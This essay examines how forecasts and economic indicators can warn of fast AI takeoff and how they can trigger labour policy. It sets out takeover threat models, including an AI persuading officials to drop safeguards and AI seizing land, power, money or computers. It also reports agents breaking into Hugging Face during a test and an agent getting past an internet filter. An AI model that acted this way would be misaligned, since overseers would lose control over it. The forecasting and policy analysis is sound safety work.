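The comment raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%, with most of the increase in cases close to the boundary. It lists factors that should slow takeoff, such as the time needed to build more computers and the fact that people and AI often produce more together than separately. It also describes AI revenue as probably the biggest unknown. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI becomes transformative, takeoff will very likely be slow. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, takeoff speed depends on how investors value the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI now have combined revenue of about $131 billion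 a year, so the question is still open.

Kokotajlo reports that Christiano read his argument and still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano replied that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy one and speed up the economy before a substantially better version existed. The rapid growth of AI revenue supports this view, but most occupations use AI only shallowly, which is evidence against it.

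Even if Christiano is right that world output will double in four years before it doubles in one, the four-year doubling could come too late to serve as a warning. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes a scenario in which a government and a technology company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to talk officials out of proper safeguards but too expensive to transform the economy. Christiano's prediction still holds in this scenario, but the four-year doubling comes after the point of no return.

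In the opposite scenario, AI alarms everyone years in advance, but robots and self-driving cars take so long to deploy that GDP growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. GDP would not have provided any of that warning. A comment on *heretical thoughts on ai* similarly argues that weak growth is evidence against a slow takeoff with economic consequences but not against one without them.

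A government can see the risk of waiting for growth figures without deciding who is right. If it thinks there is even a 30% chance that the point of no return will come before those figures show AI's impact, then waiting has a 30% chance of failing, in the cases where failure matters most.

### If AI grows and the human economy does not

GDP mostly counts goods and services that somebody pays for. An AI system that built machines for its own purposes might pay nobody, so its output could grow without raising GDP. If the system took land and power from people, GDP could collapse.

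Barnett wrote a Metaculus question on the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year. Machines need energy whoever owns them, so the question could resolve yes even if AI had pushed people aside. It pairs well with Metaculus' question on the first year in which world GDP passes the same threshold.

One commenter on a set of AGI forecasts suggested that the gap between someone's answers to an energy question and an economic question might reveal how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. But it can only do so roughly. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 30% chance that energy use will make such a jump by 2050 and a 22% chance that GDP will. The gap is eight points, but it is the difference between two other probabilities:

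30% − 22% = P(energy jumps, GDP doesn't) − P(GDP jumps, energy doesn't)

The forecaster might give these 8% and 0%, or 15% and 7%. Energy use could also jump for harmless reasons, such as very cheap solar power, and an AI system might overpower people without using much energy. An organiser should therefore ask directly for the probability that energy use jumps while GDP falls.

The energy question wouldn't give an early warning either. By the time energy use had risen by 30% in a year, the point of no return would probably have passed, and there might be nobody left to resolve the question. The question is still useful because people can compare the forecasts today.

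### A timetable for growth data

Suppose that a test in January 2028 shows an AI system capable of speeding up growth, and that firms take two years to adopt it:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| An evaluator publishes the test result | January 2028 |
| Firms have adopted the system widely | January 2030 |
| Four quarters of fast growth | January to December 2030 |
| BEA publishes its first estimate for the fourth quarter | End of January 2031 |

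These dates are hypothetical, and a two-year delay is short compared with most earlier technologies. Even so, data on the first full year of fast growth would come out three years after the test. The estimate for the first quarter of 2030 would be available that April, but a single fast quarter could also be a recovery from a bad winter. If Christiano's four-year doubling began in January 2030, nobody could confirm it until early 2034.

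Acting on the figures takes time too. The durations in this table are also assumptions:

| Decision | Time needed | Ready if work starts in January 2028 | Ready if work starts in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer changes a safety rule | 3 months | April 2028 | April 2031 |
| A retraining programme produces its first graduates | 2 years | January 2030 | January 2033 |
| A legislature passes a law and officials begin to enforce it | 3 years | January 2031 | January 2034 |

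If a legislature began work on a law when the test result came out, the law would take effect three years later, just as the growth figures were published. If it waited for those figures before starting, the law would take effect six years after the test.

Three years may be optimistic for a law. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, hiring and retraining every quarter, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for agencies to report AI-related job cuts*. Although the bill only requires reporting and has supporters in both parties, it had stalled by October 2026, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper citing a New York Times article.

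### What a forecast can do before it resolves

The main reply is that people can use a forecast as soon as somebody makes it. A labour ministry can plan today around Leila's 34% chance that developer employment will fall if C happens, without waiting for the May 2030 figures. A late resolution date mainly weakens scoring and incentives.

The delay is still a serious drawback. The growth bet of August 2026, for example, may not settle until 2034. Until enough of these questions resolve, nobody knows which forecasters to trust on growth, and the forecasters have no results to learn from. Prizes also motivate forecasters less when they are paid years later. At an interest rate of 5%, a prize of $100 payable in seven years is worth about $71 today.

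Questions about dangerous technology have a further problem, because forecasters may not expect to collect their winnings if things go badly. Suppose that a forecaster sees three possible futures for a question about explosive growth:

| Future | Chance | Growth question | Does anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes explosive growth and people stay in control | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| AI causes explosive growth and people lose control | 10% | Yes | No |
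| Growth stays ordinary | 80% | No | Yes |

The honest forecast is 20%, but a forecaster who cares only about their score can ignore the second future and answer 10 / 90, or about 11%. The government would then get a forecast that leaves out the future it most needed to know about.

### Indicators that resolve earlier

One remedy is to ask about something that should change sooner. In the growth timetable, adoption happens in 2028 and 2029, so AI revenue, AI-assisted work hours and the number of firms using AI could all change a year or two before GDP does. When asked whether share prices might also give a warning, since investors would anticipate profits from AI, Kokotajlo thought the shares of AI companies were a significantly better metric than world GDP, though still not a great one.

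An early indicator helps only if it moves with the later outcome. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that in 2026, claims for unemployment benefits did not increase when the unemployment rate did. Anyone relying on claims as an early sign of job losses from AI would have missed that rise in unemployment.

An indicator can also stay flat and then change suddenly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. A firm might install AI in 2028, keep its staff while business is good, and dismiss them when sales fall in 2030. Two years of steady employment figures would then be weak evidence that the jobs were safe. Asking what would happen to employment in a recession, with and without capability C, would reveal this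 risk earlier.

Better data would help as well. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes ways for the US government's planned AI Workforce Research Hub to collect data and analyse them often, so that policymakers can respond faster. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests starting by asking which metrics would have shown computers replacing typists, a past change that GDP missed. Counts of typists and of job advertisements for them would probably have shown it, and the same data exist for software developers today.

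### Scoring forecasters against other forecasters

An organiser can also score forecasts without waiting for the event, using a method called reciprocal scoring. Two separate groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question, and each person also predicts the other group's median. The organiser scores that prediction as soon as all the answers are in. If you expect the other group to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict its median is to estimate the true probability yourself. Forecasters who expect a catastrophe also receive their reward before it would happen.

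A weakness of comparing one group's forecasts with another's is that both groups can make the same mistake. In forecasts of 2025 AI revenue, the medians of the two small Metaculus groups differed from the main survey's median by only 2% and 14%, but were 48% and 40% below the actual figure.

The method also puts people at a disadvantage when they know something that others don't. Suppose an engineer has good reason to give a 40% chance of a large fall in developer employment, but expects the other group's median to be 15%. She will score best by answering 15%, so the organiser will never hear her reason. To prevent this, the organiser can also ask for her own forecast and score it when the question resolves. Reciprocal scores are then a reasonable way to keep people working carefully for several years, but they don't show who is right.

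### Choosing questions by value of information

If an organiser can afford only a few questions, it makes sense to choose those whose answers would teach people the most. The value of information of a question is how much learning its answer is expected to change a forecast or decision that matters. A simple way to measure it is the average change in the forecast, weighted by the probability of each answer:

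value = P(yes) × change if yes + P(no) × change if no

Hana, an invented official, gives a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI by 2040. She considers three questions:

| Question | Chance of yes | Her 10% after yes | Her 10% after no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does C resolve yes by the end of 2028? | 80% | 11% | 6% | 1.6 points |
| Does a developer have to shut down an AI system that has seized money or computers, by the end of 2029? | 10% | 28% | 8% | 3.6 points |
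| Does world output grow by 15% in a year by the end of 2033? | 4% | 22% | 9.5% | 1.0 points |

A yes on the growth question would change Hana's mind a lot, but she thinks a yes is so unlikely that she expects to learn little from the question. If she has to make a recommendation in 2030, the growth question will probably still be unresolved. The incident question is the most informative.

The most informative question isn't always the most useful one. Suppose Hana will recommend a strict licensing law if her probability is at least 7%. She would recommend it today, and the only answer in the table that would change her mind is a "no" to C, the software test, because it would lower her probability to 6%. The software test is therefore more useful for this decision than the incident question, even though it changes her probability less than half as much on average.

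In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate of the probability of extinction. They then wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers.

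Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of the event in each question, and how their probability of extinction would change if it happened or didn't. The researchers compared 13 of the 75 questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

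The scores are percentages of the maximum possible value of information:

| Question | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes, movement or other rights | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI system that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
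| Best platform question, on success in aligning superintelligent AI | Platforms | 0.28% |

The question about 2030 revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, is about uptake. It ranked third of 23, which is evidence against leaving impact questions out of safety work. The eight judges expected to learn more about extinction from it than from any of the platform questions, including two on whether machines would match human intelligence. The experts tended instead to prefer questions about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had made AI safe.

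The study is small, and the ninefold figure is based on eight people's estimates of how they would change their minds. Nobody can check those estimates until the questions begin to resolve in 2030. The judges were sceptical about AI risk, while the experts were highly concerned about it, so the study can't separate the effects of expertise and prior opinion. The comparison also slightly favours the interviews, because forecasting platforms don't try to find questions that are informative about extinction.

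Even the best question scored only about 6% of the maximum, so a few good questions are unlikely to settle the debate. Because the method is also expensive, McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, or using language models or paid crowds for part of the work. An organiser of paired questions could copy the easiest part by asking a few forecasters how each answer would change a forecast or decision they care about, and dropping the pairs that would change nothing.

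### Decisions that depend on capability

AI developers generally base safety decisions on what a model can do and how it behaves, so they don't need economic data. OpenAI's limits on Astra and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are both examples.

Incidents led OpenAI to pause training twice in 2026, and waiting for an employment report would have made no sense in either case. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training again after an agent got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

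Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes the same division in its proposals to government. One framework covers independent evaluation of advanced AI and would give governments authority to block dangerous deployments, while the other covers workers and the distribution of AI's benefits.

### Decisions that depend on economic data

Retraining, taxes and income support are different, because a test score can't show who has lost a job. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI's labour market impacts that members of the US Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. Some later proposals tie a policy directly to the unemployment rate:

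| Proposal | Trigger | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ron Wyden's bill, October 2026 | Unemployment reaches 8.5% | 52 weeks of unemployment benefits instead of up to 26 |
| Bill by Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs, August 2026 | Unemployment rises | A higher tax on AI companies' token use, to pay for new jobs |
| Anthropic's economic framework, June 2026 | Unemployment of about 10% | More income support and retraining, and rules to slow displacement |

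CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes the two bills. Anthropic (2026) chose the unemployment rate as its main trigger because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but the framework would also constrain the company. At the 10% unemployment level, Anthropic supports government rules that manage the pace of displacement, if they apply to every firm.

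None of the three triggers requires proof that AI caused the unemployment. This is sensible for benefits, since a programmer who loses her job in a recession needs the money as much as one replaced by AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* similarly favours ordinary unemployment insurance because it already exists in every state and can respond to many kinds of shock. The token tax is harder to defend on these grounds, because it would also rise in a recession that AI companies had nothing to do with.

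The unemployment rate can also miss people who give up looking for work. If 62 of every 100 adults are in the labour force and three of them are unemployed, the rate is 4.8%. If four more lose their jobs and look for new ones, it rises to 7 / 62, or 11.3%, above Anthropic's 10%. If those four leave the labour force instead, it rises only to 3 / 58, or 5.2%. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected participation to fall under rapid AI progress, so this could easily happen. Anthropic recommends also watching participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income.

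A trigger may work as designed and still take effect late. If unemployment started at 4.5% and rose by 0.2 points a month, it would take 20 months to reach Wyden's 8.5% threshold. Someone who lost their job in the first month would run out of ordinary benefits after six months. The trigger would work much better in a sudden crash. Anthropic notes that the existing programme for extending benefits, which dates from 1970, can also start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

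Some measures can't wait for a trigger. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all Americans, starting before disruption is visible because the money needs years to grow. It also wants states to modernise the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits, many of which were overwhelmed during the pandemic.

Governments can reduce the delay by using the two series for different steps. After a strong capability result, they can write the law, fix the payment systems and choose the trigger. Payments can then begin when the unemployment rate reaches that trigger. In the growth timetable, a legislature that made these preparations in January 2028 would lose no time to debate when the jobs disappeared.

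### When a capability never reaches the economy

Acting on capability alone can waste money. In 2025, according to CBS News, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. So far, economists have seen no major displacement. The five years run until 2030, so the warning may still prove right. But a state that had responded by retraining its software developers as nurses would have moved them out of an occupation where employment was still rising.

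Whether to act early depends on the cost of a false alarm. Take Leila's 34% chance of a large fall in developer employment if C happens, and two invented programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Benefit if employment falls | Probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain 50,000 developers now | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| Design the courses and sign up colleges now, and retrain later if needed | $50 million | $300 million | 17% |

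At 34%, the ministry should prepare the courses but not start teaching. It would need much stronger evidence of job losses, such as two years of falling employment, to justify the full programme.

For safety rules, a capability result is a false alarm only if the test was wrong about what the system could do or the ability turns out to be harmless. Low uptake alone doesn't make it one, because under Kokotajlo's hoarding scenario the most dangerous systems might never be for sale. Pausing unnecessarily for two weeks is also a smaller mistake than passing a point of no return, which a developer can't undo.
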